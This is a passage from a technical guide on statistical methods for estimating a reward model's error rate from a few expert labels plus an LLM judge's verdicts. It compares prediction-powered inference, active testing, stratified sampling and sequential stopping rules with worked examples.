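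The correction would recover the true rate if the auditor knew the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, but the auditor has to estimate both from expert labels. Only labels that reveal a real error help estimate sensitivity, and 200 random labels contain about 28 of those. With 20 labels, 5% of audits find no errors, so the correction is undefined.

The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates real errors from sound picks. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags at random. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies every sampling error when J is small. It can also give impossible answers. In the example, the corrected error rate would be negative if the estimated specificity were 78% instead of 88%.

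J also determines how much any method can save. The squared correlation between the judge's flags and the real errors, which is the share of variance that tuned PPI can remove, equals

$$\rho^2 = J^2 \cdot \frac{p(1-p)}{F(1-F)}$$

where $F$ is the judge's flag rate. For the example, 0.598² × 0.120 / 0.16 = 0.27. Halving J would cut the saving to a quarter if the flag rate stayed the same.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the sensitivity-specificity correction with PPI. They proved that, with many labels, untuned PPI has a smaller variance than the correction for every judge that is better than chance but imperfect. PPI tuned with the best λ is at least as good as untuned PPI and reaches the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no labels. In simulations with 2,000 items and about 20, 100 or 200 human labels, the correction's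 intervals were roughly ten times as wide as tuned PPI's when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%.

The team then used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes (41 to 49 per comparison) as the human labels and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times, computing a 90% interval each time.

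| Method | Average interval width | Contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | too narrow to use | 0% of the time in some comparisons |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| Untuned PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.27 to 0.30 | close to 90% |

An interval 0.76 wide on a scale from 0 to 1 is almost useless to an auditor. Tuned PPI looks better, but the study didn't report intervals from the human labels alone. The ordinary formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 for that many labels when the win rate is near one half, so these judges don't appear to have saved any human labels. J ranged from only 0.14 to 0.46, which corresponds to removing about 2% to 22% of the variance, before accounting for the error added by estimating λ.

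### Fitting a model of the judge's mistakes

Maximum likelihood estimates the error rate and the judge's reliability together. The auditor looks for the values that make the observed labels most probable. Let $u$ be the judge's sensitivity and $v$ its false-flag rate, which is one minus the specificity, so the judge's flag rate is $F = pu + (1-p)v$. The logarithm of the probability of the data is

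$$n_{11}\log(pu) + n_{10}\log(p(1-u)) + n_{01}\log((1-p)v) + n_{00}\log((1-p)(1-v)) + m_1\log F + m_0\log(1-F)$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of real errors that the judge flagged, and $n_{10}$ is the number it missed. Of the correct picks, the judge flagged $n_{01}$ and did not flag $n_{00}$. The last two terms cover the pairs that no expert labeled, of which the judge flagged $m_1$ and did not flag $m_0$.

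For a yes-or-no judge, the formula gives the same estimate as post-stratification, though it looks very different from PPI. The draw of 200 labels in the previous section had counts of 23, 8, 23 and 146, and the best fit to them is an error rate of 14.2%, a sensitivity of 71% and a false-flag rate of 12%. Chen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood and tuned PPI have the same variance when there are many labels.

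*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* limits $u$ and $v$ so that a small sample can't push them to implausible values. It derives the limits from the expert labels. It starts with every sensitivity equally likely, updates on the labels, and keeps the central 75% of the resulting distribution. For the draw of 200, this allows a sensitivity of about 64% to 81% and a false-flag rate of about 11% to 17%. The unrestricted fit is already inside both ranges, so the estimate stays at 14.2%.

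The restriction reduces variance but adds bias. A range that covers 75% of the probability will exclude the true value fairly often, which pulls the estimate in the wrong direction. The paper reports a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than methods without grouping. A version that also groups pairs by the judge's confidence was up to about 30% better than the strongest competitor. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A lower mean squared error doesn't guarantee that a confidence interval has the right coverage. The method is more attractive when the limits come from an outside source, such as a large earlier audit of the same judge, provided the judge is still as reliable as it was then.

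### Borrowing strength across domains

Maven, the method from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, combines expert and crowd labels in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats related unknowns, such as the error rates in different domains, as draws from a common distribution. The estimate for a domain with few expert labels therefore also uses data from the other domains.

In the simplest version, the estimate for a domain is a weighted average of its own result and the overall rate:

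$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{domain's rate} + (1 - w) \times \text{overall rate}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard error of the domain's own rate and $\tau$ is the typical spread of true rates between domains. The smallest specialty in the section on stratified sampling received 10 labels and had a standard error of 11 points. If $\tau$ is 4 points, $w$ is 16 / (16 + 121) = 0.12. If the expert found four errors in those 10 labels, the model's estimate would be 17% instead of 40%.

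That is sensible if the four errors were bad luck. But if the reward model is wrong 40% of the time in that specialty, the estimate hides the problem the auditor wanted to find. Ten labels can't distinguish the two cases, so the estimate depends heavily on $\tau$, which the auditor can estimate well only with many domains.

Many Bayesian models of crowd labels also assume that workers make mistakes independently once the true answer is known. If five workers share a misconception, the model treats their labels as five independent pieces of evidence and assigns high probability to the wrong answer. A PPI interval stays valid when the crowd is wrong, as long as there are enough random expert labels, but a Bayesian interval is reliable only if the model describes the crowd's mistakes reasonably well.

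### Pooling several judges

An auditor with several judges can combine them into one stronger signal. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* tests calibrated pooling of many judges on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. In the textbook version of pooling, each judge's vote counts according to its accuracy $a$ on expert labels, with weight

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Judges that are right 86%, 80% and 70% of the time get weights of 1.82, 1.39 and 0.85. If the best judge prefers one response and the other two prefer the alternative, the two outvote the best judge by 2.23 to 1.82, and the formula gives their choice a 60% chance of being right. If all three agree, the formula gives 98%.

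The 98% is too high when judges make the same mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine did. The auditor can reduce this overconfidence by fitting the pool's combined score to expert verdicts, but 200 labels from a specialist field are enough to fit only a few parameters.

Treating the pool's output as the answer therefore replaces one biased judge with another. It is safer to feed the pooled probability into tuned PPI, or to group the pairs by it, because the pool's mistakes then widen the interval without biasing the estimate. Fitting the weights and measuring the correction require separate labels, for the same reasons as when fine-tuning a judge.

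### When the judge's error rates don't carry over

Reusing a correction learned on one pool for the next requires no new expert labels, but it relies on an assumption about what stays the same. Reweighting the old groups assumes that the reward model's error rate within each group stays the same. The sensitivity-specificity correction assumes that the judge still catches the same share of real errors and wrongly flags the same share of sound picks. If the reward model's overall error rate changes, the two assumptions can't both hold, except in special cases.

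The table shows two ways the example's pool might change. The first row is the new policy's pool from the section on choosing outputs, where half the pairs are in group B and the error rates within the groups are unchanged. In the second row, the reward model's error rate rises to 30% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which raises the judge's flag rate to 29.6%.

| What changes | True error rate | Old group rates, reweighted | Old sensitivity and specificity |
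|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all pairs are now disagreements | 27.5% | 27.5% | 64% |
| The reward model makes more errors | 30% | 18% | 30% |

Each method is exactly right in one case and badly wrong in the other. The auditor can't tell from the judge's labels on the new pool which case applies, and so needs some new expert labels.

Fiedler compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Applying one set of sensitivity and specificity estimates to both models wrongly put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the comparison also wrongly put Gemma 3 behind, by 22 points.

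Tuned PPI with separate expert labels for each model found the right winner, but it estimated the gap at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. Sharing labels between models doesn't avoid the problem either. Fiedler shows that with shared labels the PPI estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, which turns it into the sensitivity-specificity correction.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared correction. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On the maths questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the true gap between the models was only 0.3 points. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points, with intervals that excluded a tie.

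Small audits also estimate J imprecisely. With 200 random labels in the example, J has a standard error of about 9 points, mostly because sensitivity is estimated from only 28 real errors. If the auditor repeated the audit on a new pool, the two estimates of J would have to differ by about 25 points for the difference to be statistically significant. An auditor who can't afford fresh labels should compute the error rate under both assumptions and report both results, since the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of assumption.

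### Choosing a method

Where the expert labels come from matters most, because no estimator can fix labels drawn from the wrong pool. The choice of estimator then depends on the number of labels and how well the judge's flags track real errors. An earlier audit, if there is one, is a better source for the judge's correlation, since 20 labels can't measure it reliably.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
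| Expert labels come only from an older pool | Buy new labels; otherwise report both carry-over assumptions |
| Fewer than about 25 labels from this pool | Expert labels alone with an exact interval, or a λ fixed from an earlier audit |
| 25 to 100 labels, correlation above about 0.3 | Group by the judge's verdict; use ridge regression for a graded score |
| 25 to 100 labels, weak or unknown judge | Expert labels alone |
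| More than 100 labels | Group by the verdict, or cross-fitted PPI for a graded score |
| Many domains with a few labels each | Hierarchical model, with the raw rate for each domain alongside |

The cut-offs are approximate and come from the example's figures and the results above. They should be higher when errors are rarer than 14%, because λ then depends on even fewer real errors. The sensitivity-specificity correction is worth using mainly when a large earlier study has measured the judge's error rates and the auditor has good reason to believe they still hold. With 200 fresh labels and a correlation of 0.52, the company in the example should group by the judge's verdict.

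## Choosing each item by its expected error

Grouping by the judge's verdict gives all 8,000 pairs in group A the same chance of reaching an expert, even if the judge's confidence is much higher for some pairs than for others. Active selection gives each pair its own inclusion probability, the chance that the pair goes to an expert. This probability is high for pairs on which the judge's verdict is probably wrong and low for the rest. The estimate then weights each expert label to correct for these unequal probabilities.

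### The estimator

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this kind of sampling with PPI. Each pair has a prediction $f_i$ between 0 and 1 of whether the reward model is wrong on it, and an inclusion probability $\pi_i$ (unrelated to the policy π in the section on choosing outputs). The audit has four steps:

1. Set the inclusion probabilities so that they add up to 200 over the pool.
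2. For each pair, draw a random number that sends the pair to an expert with probability $\pi_i$.
3. Subtract the prediction from each expert verdict and divide the difference by the pair's inclusion probability.
4. Add these corrections to the sum of all 10,000 predictions and divide by 10,000.

With $\xi_i = 1$ if an expert labelled the pair and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + (e_i - f_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

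Over repeated audits, $\xi_i$ averages $\pi_i$, so $\xi_i/\pi_i$ averages 1. The predictions then cancel, and each pair contributes its true $e_i$ on average. As with PPI, bad predictions don't bias the estimate, as long as every inclusion probability is above zero. If every pair has the same inclusion probability (0.02 in the example), the formula is untuned PPI.

Suppose the predicted chance of error is 5% for every pair in group A and 50% for every pair in group B, and experts label one pair in 63 from A and one in 27 from B. That is 127 and 73 labels on average, the Neyman split. The predictions add up to 1,400 errors. If the experts find 6 errors in 127 pairs from A, 0.35 fewer than predicted, the correction is −0.35 × 63 = −22. If they find 37 in 73 pairs from B, 0.5 more than predicted, the correction is about +14. The total is 1,392 errors, or 13.9%, the same as the stratified estimate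 from the same labels.

The number of labels varies because step 2 draws items at random. It averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the company should budget for about 230 labels or use a version that draws a fixed number.

### The best inclusion probabilities

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\text{Var}(e) + \text{mean of } (e_i - f_i)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)\right]$$

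A pair adds a lot of variance if the prediction misses badly and the pair had little chance of selection. Write $s_i^2$ for the expected squared mistake on pair $i$. The part of the variance that the auditor controls is the sum of $s_i^2/\pi_i$. Minimising it is the problem that Neyman allocation solves, now with single pairs as the groups, and the answer is

$$\pi_i \propto s_i = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(e_i - f_i)^2]}$$

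Like Neyman's formula, this rule needs numbers the auditor doesn't have yet. Zrnic and Candès call it an oracle rule and approximate it with a second model, trained on old labels to predict how large the first model's mistakes will be.

In the example, a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts predicts 0 in group A and 1 in group B. Its expected squared errors are 0.05 and 0.50, so the rule selects 112 pairs from A and 88 from B for expert labeling, and the standard error is 2.3 points. This is lower than with a random draw and the same judge (2.6) but higher than with grouping and Neyman allocation (1.9), because the raw verdicts overcorrect here, as they do in untuned PPI. Replacing the verdicts with calibrated probabilities of 5% and 50% removes that problem and lowers the standard error to 1.9.

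The table adds the judge from the section on correcting cheap labels. The judge's calibrated probabilities sort the pool into four sets, with error rates of 2%, 8%, 20% and 80%.

| What the judge supplies | Standard error with random selection | Standard error with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts, used as 0 and 1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Calibrated rates for the two groups | 2.1 | 1.9 |
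| Calibrated rates for four sets | 1.9 | 1.7 |

With four sets, 200 labels give about the same precision as 400 random ones without a judge. Most of that gain comes from the predictions, since 200 randomly selected labels with the same judge are already equivalent to 348. On data from opinion research, the census and protein science, Zrnic and Candès report saving over 80% of the labels in their best case. That figure compares their method with classical inference, which uses no predictions, so it also combines the gain from predictions with the gain from choosing which items to label.

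An auditor who has a probability of error for each pair should sample in proportion to its square root, a step that is easy to miss. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler score without the square root, twice the smaller of the predicted probability and its complement. This score is proportional to the chance that the likelier answer is wrong, which is 5% in group A and 50% in group B. Sampling in proportion to those chances would send 57 pairs from A and 143 from B, and with yes-or-no verdicts the standard error would be 2.6, the same as for a random draw. The two match because, if $\pi_i$ is proportional to $s_i^2$, then $s_i^2/\pi_i$ is the same for every pair and equals the average that uniform sampling would give.

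### Active testing and LURE

Machine learning researchers separately developed similar methods for active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label for its training. The chosen examples are harder or more unusual than average, which biases an average over them. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows how to remove this bias. It also finds that the bias can help when training a neural network on little data, because it counteracts overfitting. That benefit does not apply to an audit.

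Their levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE) applies when the auditor picks pairs one at a time and never picks the same pair twice. Simple inverse weighting fails there, because every labelled pair leaves the pool and changes the chances of the rest. LURE uses the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N - n}{N - m}\left(\frac{1}{(N - m + 1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

for the pair drawn at step $m$, where $q_m$ is the chance that this pair had of being the one drawn at that step. The estimated error rate is the average of $v_m e_m$ over the $n$ labels. At step $m$ there are $N - m + 1$ pairs left, so the inner fraction compares the chance under a uniform draw with the actual chance. A uniform draw gives every pair a weight of 1. So does labelling the whole pool, because the factor in front then falls to zero for every draw but the last, which has only one pair to choose from.

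If the expected number of labels is 127 from group A and 73 from group B, a pair in B is drawn at about 1.8 times the uniform rate and has a weight of about 0.55, while a pair in A has a weight of about 1.26. With 6 errors in A and 37 in B, the estimate is (6 × 1.26 + 37 × 0.55) / 200, or 14%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the selection rule gives every remaining pair some chance of being drawn, and that a rule which never draws certain pairs makes the estimate too low because it misses their errors. In this example, never drawing from group A would make the estimate about 4 points too low.

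In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) asked which selection rule works best with LURE for measuring a finished model. They draw each item with probability proportional to its expected loss. Since that loss isn't known in advance, they estimate it with a surrogate, a second model that predicts the true label, and retrain the surrogate as labels come in when that is practical.

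Experiments with active testing on image classifiers are directly relevant to the choice of a judge. Selecting items by the classifier's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than random sampling when the classifier had been trained on only 250 pictures of clothing. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate in that test. On a larger task, the classifier's own uncertainty understated the true loss on some items by orders of magnitude, because the classifier was confidently wrong about them. An ensemble of several classifiers caught most of these errors. With ensembles as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter of the labels that random sampling needed on two simpler image sets, and about half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

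A reward model's own margin has the same weakness, so a different model should supply the selection score.

The expected-loss rule also omits the square root. For an error rate, the loss is 0 or 1, so the expected loss is the chance of an error. In the example, LURE would have a standard error of 2.5 points, no better than 200 random labels with no judge. Using the square root of the chance of an error would reduce that to 2.0 points. Kossen and colleagues measured gains when estimating accuracy, so real surrogates can do better than this arithmetic suggests, most plausibly by identifying many items on which the model is almost never wrong.

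### Active testing for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is a large language model. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt and using its predictions to score every item once. Active testing with this fixed surrogate estimated the average loss of Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks, with a median squared error 32% lower than random sampling over budgets of up to 400 labels. Because the error is squared, random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to match it.

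The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. A 7-billion-parameter model worked well for choosing items to test a 70-billion-parameter one, and so did the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. An auditor therefore doesn't need the most expensive judge to choose which items the experts label.

The estimates were poor when the 70-billion-parameter model served as the surrogate for a model of the same size on movie reviews, which Berrada and colleagues traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. A strong surrogate gives an easy item a low chance of selection, so if that item is selected and its reference label is wrong, the mistake probably enters the average with a large weight. Expert mistakes could have the same effect on an audit. With 127 labels in group A, each label represents 63 pairs and one expert error moves the estimate by 0.6 points, compared with 8 points if the group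 had only ten labels.

Berrada and colleagues also proposed estimating the precision of a single run by resampling the weighted losses many times. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. The resampling treats the losses as independent, although each draw depended on the earlier ones.

### Adding the judge's labels to active testing

LURE uses the judge to choose pairs but ignores its verdicts when computing the average. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (PPAT), put them back in. With $F$ for the judge's flag rate over the whole pool, 20% in the example, their estimator is

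$$\hat{p}_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} v_m\left[e_m - \lambda\,(f_m - F)\right]$$

As with power tuning, the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and λ = 0 gives LURE. The selection rule changes too, because the auditor now has to average what is left after the subtraction. At each step, a pair still in the pool is drawn with a chance proportional to

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\left(e_i - \lambda(f_i - F)\right)^2\right]}$$

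where the expectation comes from a surrogate. This version has the square root, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues note that it approximates the ideal rule better than an expected absolute value does.

Because λ affects both the estimate and the choice of pairs, its best value can't be found from a single audit. They suggest fixing λ at 1 for a judge that predicts the losses well and at 0.5 otherwise, or estimating the best λ from power tuning as labels arrive. In the example, that λ is 0.45, and the rule then selects about 133 pairs from group A and 67 from group B. The standard error is 1.96 points, compared with 2.04 for LURE with its square root. Both errors are slightly larger than the 1.94 from two fixed groups because the number of draws from each group still varies.

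The experiments used four public regression datasets and two image-classification sets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. PPAT had a lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE and a method that fills in the missing labels from a surrogate, with two exceptions. The filling-in method sometimes had lower error at very small budgets, though its estimates are biased. On one image set, PPAT with λ = 1 only matched random sampling. Random sampling beat LURE on both image sets. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues think the surrogate tracked the true losses poorly there, and that PPAT suffered less because the judge's predictions had already removed some of the variation.

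They also replaced one part of PPAT at a time. Its selection rule did worse with an ordinary LURE average, and its estimator did worse with random selection or LURE's selection rule. They derived a confidence interval with a proof, which LURE had lacked, and its coverage reached the intended 90% at least as quickly as the alternatives did. The proof is for large samples. Their estimate of λ changed only once every 100 labels, so an audit of 200 labels would use the starting guess for half of them.

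The main results in these three studies are medians, which can hide a few runs where a single item that was unlikely to be sampled received a very large weight. An overconfident judge makes such runs more likely.

### What an overconfident judge does to the interval

Suppose the judge in the example gives a 99.3% probability that the reward model is right on each pair in group A, when the reward model is actually right on 95% of them, and a 50% probability on each pair in group B. An auditor who samples in proportion to the judge's reported uncertainty will send the experts about 10 pairs from group A and 190 from group B.

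The weighted estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 5.6 points, more than twice that of 200 random labels. Each of the ten labels in A now represents 800 pairs, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many of the ten are errors. The table assumes that the experts find the expected 95 errors in group B.

| Errors among ten labels in A | Share of audits | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
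|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 8.6% to 11.4% |
| 1 | 32% | 18% | 2% to 34% |
| 2 | 7% | 26% | 5% to 47% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 34% or more | very wide |

The estimates average 14%, as the theory predicts, but no likely result is close to that. In 60% of audits the interval excludes the true rate, and those intervals look the most precise. In those audits, the auditor would also see many labels and a correctly weighted estimate. The only sign of trouble is the zero in group A, which looks like confirmation of the judge's prediction.

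The square-root rule would have limited the loss of precision. With the same overconfident probabilities, it selects about 79 pairs from A and 121 from B for expert labeling, and the standard error is 2.2 points. That rule would also fail if the judge's probabilities were even more overconfident.

### Mixing with uniform sampling

Zrnic and Candès recommend blending the active plan with a uniform one:

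$$\pi_i^{\text{mixed}} = (1-\tau)\,\pi_i + \tau\,\frac{n}{N}$$

Setting τ = 0.5 averages the plan of 10 and 190 labels with the proportional split of 160 and 40. The result is 85 and 115 labels, and the standard error falls back to 2.1 points.

| Uniform share τ | Labels in A | Labels in B | Standard error | Chance of no errors in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 190 | 5.6 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 175 | 3.6 | 28% |
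| 0.25 | 48 | 152 | 2.6 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 115 | 2.1 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 122 | 78 | 1.9 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 160 | 40 | 2.1 | under 0.1% |

Making even a tenth of the sampling uniform removes a third of the standard error. This protection adds little error when the judge turns out to be reliable. If the active plan had been the ideal split of 127 and 73, a half-and-half mix would have raised the standard error only from 1.94 to 1.97.

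With τ = 0.5, every pair keeps at least half its uniform chance of selection. However good or bad the judge is, the sampling part of the variance is then at most double what uniform sampling would give with the same predictions, and the standard error is at most about 1.4 times as large. Zrnic and Candès use 0.5 as their default when they choose labels one at a time. When old labels are available, they pick the τ that would have given the lowest variance on those labels.

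### Learning how far to trust the scores

A fixed τ of 0.5 is a guess. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) try to learn the right blend from data. They define a path of sampling plans from the active plan to the uniform one, all with the same expected number of labels, and estimate the variance at each point. One path is the mixture above. Another, which worked better in their tests, multiplies powers of the two probabilities, $\pi_i^{1-\rho}(n/N)^{\rho}$, and rescales the product to the budget. With only two groups, both paths pass through the same splits, so the choice of path matters only when the scores take many values.

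Estimating the variance requires a model of the judge's mistakes. If the auditor builds the active plan from that model and then uses the same model to check the plan, the plan will always appear to be the best. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the model is wrong. For each point on the path between uniform sampling and the active plan, they find the errors in the model that would increase the variance most, up to a limit on the errors' total size. They then choose the point with the lowest worst-case variance. A larger limit moves the plan towards uniform sampling.

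They tested the method on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating how many people approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. They first bought a batch of ordinary labels, which counted towards the budget, and used it to fit the model of mistakes. When that batch was small, plain active sampling was clearly worse than uniform sampling, and it became better only as the batch grew. The robust plan was never worse than either. A similar test on the link between age and income in Californian census data gave the same result.

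Three further tests are closer to an audit with a language-model judge. GPT-4o labelled articles for political slant, requests for politeness and headlines for misinformation, and stated its confidence in each label. Choosing items for human labelling in proportion to the model's stated doubt often gave wide confidence intervals, because the model was overconfident and some items had a tiny chance of being chosen. The robust plan was essentially never worse than uniform sampling, and was sometimes much better than both other methods.

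The theorem behind the method guarantees that, with many labels and a good estimate of the best blend, the result can't have a higher variance than either end of the path. With 200 labels, neither condition is sure to hold. If the company used 60 labels in the first batch, about 48 would come from group A, with two or three errors expected among them and a 9% chance of none. Li and colleagues also say that the result is sensitive to the limit they place on the model's errors. They set this limit by cross-validation, which also requires labels.

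*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) keeps the judge's uncertainty score but does not assume that the labelling probability should rise linearly with it. OPAL fits a smooth curve from score to probability, choosing the one that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. The curve can level off at both ends, so that very low scores don't get near-zero probabilities and very high ones don't use up the budget. Fitting the curve is a convex problem, so a standard solver will find the best curve rather than a local optimum.

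The curve can also be tailored to quantities other than averages. Ma and Candès used public chest X-rays and an existing image classifier to estimate the odds ratio of an enlarged heart between patients aged 40 or over and younger patients. OPAL's labels gave as precise an estimate as nearly three times as many random labels, a larger gain than from uniform sampling or sampling in proportion to uncertainty. The study's budgets covered 10% to 20% of the X-rays. The example audit labels 2% of its pool, which leaves far less data for fitting a curve.

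An auditor might use the same idea to compare the reward model's odds of error in two domains. To estimate the log of the odds ratio, the ideal chance of selecting a pair is proportional to the expected size of the prediction's mistake divided by the product of the domain's share of the pool and $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the domain's error rate. Suppose one domain has 1,000 pairs and the other has 9,000, with equal error rates and equally good predictions. Each pair in the small domain should then be nine times as likely to be selected as a pair in the large one, so each domain gets 100 of the 200 labels. A plan designed to estimate the overall error rate would give the small domain about 20.

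### Balancing a cheap rater against a dear one

The methods so far assume that the judge has already labelled the whole pool for nothing. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, instead fix a total budget and work out how many items the cheap rater should label and how many of those should go on to the expensive one. The estimator is that of Zrnic and Candès. If every judged item has the same chance of reaching the expert, the best chance is

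$$\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{judge}}}{c_{\text{expert}}} \cdot \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(e) - \text{MSE}}}$$

where $c$ is the price of a label and MSE is the judge's mean squared mistake. If the MSE is close to the variance of the expert labels or above it, the formula no longer applies and every item should go to the expert. That happens with the example's raw verdicts, which have an MSE of 0.14 against a variance of 0.12. Replacing them with the rates of 5% and 50% lowers the MSE to 0.088, and the judge becomes worth using.

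Suppose an expert label costs $12.50, a judge label costs one cent and the company has $2,500. Under the formula, experts label 4.7% of judged pairs, so the budget covers about 4,200 judged pairs and 197 expert labels. The standard error would be 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 for expert labels alone. Judging all 10,000 pairs would leave money for 192 expert labels and give almost the same precision, so the choice between the two matters little at these prices.

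If the judge costs a dollar per pair, as one that reasons at length might, the saving disappears. The formula would still lead to using the judge, because it includes the cost of the judge's labels even when experts label every item. An auditor should therefore also compute the error from spending the whole budget on experts.

Angelopoulos and colleagues arrive at the same square root, with a ceiling, when the chance of an expert label varies from item to item. The chance rises in proportion to the expected size of the judge's mistake up to a threshold, and every item above the threshold goes to the expert. In simulations with known answers, this rule beat the best fixed rate when the judge was much more accurate on some items than on others, and made little difference when the judge's mistakes were about the same size everywhere. The paper also notes that the best rule in this whole family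 of methods depends on how wrong the judge is, which is hard to estimate at the start of an audit, when there are few labels.

### When active selection beats uniform sampling

Suppose the auditor knew the expected size of every mistake. The saving over uniform sampling, with the same predictions, would be about

$$1 - \frac{(\text{mean of } s_i)^2}{\text{mean of } s_i^2}$$

of the expert labels. It is zero if every $s_i$ is the same and grows as they spread out. In the example it is 14%, whether the judge sorts the pairs into two groups or four. If the mistakes averaged 0.1 in size on 90% of the pool and 0.5 on the rest, it would be 42%.

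The possible loss is larger. Suppose the selection score is unrelated to the judge's mistakes and makes half the pairs four times as likely to be selected as the other half. The variance then rises by 56%. Mixing that plan half and half with uniform sampling cuts the increase to about 10%. In the two-group example with good scores, the same mixing gives up only about 3% of the variance. Mixing is therefore a good choice for an auditor who has never checked the judge's confidence against experts.

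Active selection makes most sense when the judge gives finely graded scores, an earlier audit has shown that experts find more errors where the scores are less certain, and the pool contains many pairs on which the judge is almost never wrong. When the judge gives only a verdict or a few levels of confidence, as in the company example, two to four groups with Neyman allocation achieve the same precision, and the auditor can fix the number of labels in each group in advance. Uniform sampling with the judge's labels as a correction is safer still if the confidence scores are untested or come from the reward model itself.

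An auditor who has old expert labels from a random draw can use them to test a sampling plan before collecting new ones. For each old pair, the auditor squares the difference between the judge's predicted error rate and the actual outcome (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), divides by the chance that the new plan would select that pair, and averages the results. In the first audit's 200 labels, there were 8 errors among 160 pairs in group A and 20 among 40 in group B, and the judge predicted error rates of 5% and 50%. The average is 4.4 for uniform sampling and 3.8 for the Neyman split. For a plan that takes 10 labels from group A and 190 from group B, it is about 31, which means seven times the variance of uniform sampling.

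## Stopping, checking and reporting the audit

Expert labels usually arrive in batches, so an auditor can compute the error rate after each batch and stop once the answer looks settled. The 95% intervals in the earlier sections don't allow for this. They have a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the auditor computes them once, at a number of labels fixed in advance. An auditor who computes ten intervals and may stop at any of them has ten chances to stop at one that misses.

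### False alarms from repeated looks

Suppose the company labels its 200 pairs in ten batches of 20 and recomputes the interval after each batch. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals misses the true rate is about 19%. It would be 40% if the intervals were independent, but they share most of their labels. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulated school trials in which the treatment had no effect and tested for an effect after every ten pupils added to each group. By the tenth test, 19.5% of the trials had given a false alarm, and by the hundredth, 37.6%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the false-alarm rate can reach 100% if the sample may grow without limit.

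The misses matter most when the auditor wants a particular answer. Suppose the company approves the reward model once the whole interval lies below 20%, and the true rate is exactly 20%. With one planned look, the company wrongly approves the model about 2.5% of the time, and with ten looks it does so about 10% of the time. *Data monitoring committees for clinical trials evaluating treatments of COVID-19* (2020) found the same increase, from 2.5% to about 10%, when a committee repeatedly checks a trial for harm.

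Stopping when the interval is narrow enough has a similar fault, because the interval's width depends on the errors found. If the rule is to stop at a margin of ±5 points, an auditor using the normal formula will stop after the first batch whenever it contains no errors, and will report 0% ± 0. If the true error rate is 14%, this happens in 5% of audits.

### Planned looks and confidence sequences

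The easiest remedy is to wait until all 200 labels are in before computing anything. An auditor who needs interim results can fix the number and timing of the looks in advance and use a wider interval at each one, as clinical trials do. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule uses the same multiplier at every look, which for ten looks is 2.56 standard errors instead of 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 rule makes the early intervals extremely wide and leaves nearly all of the 5% error probability for the final look, where the multiplier is 2.09.

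A confidence sequence goes further and allows a look after every label, with no schedule at all. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of labels $n$. As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, it differs from a series of ordinary intervals in where the words "for every $n$" go:

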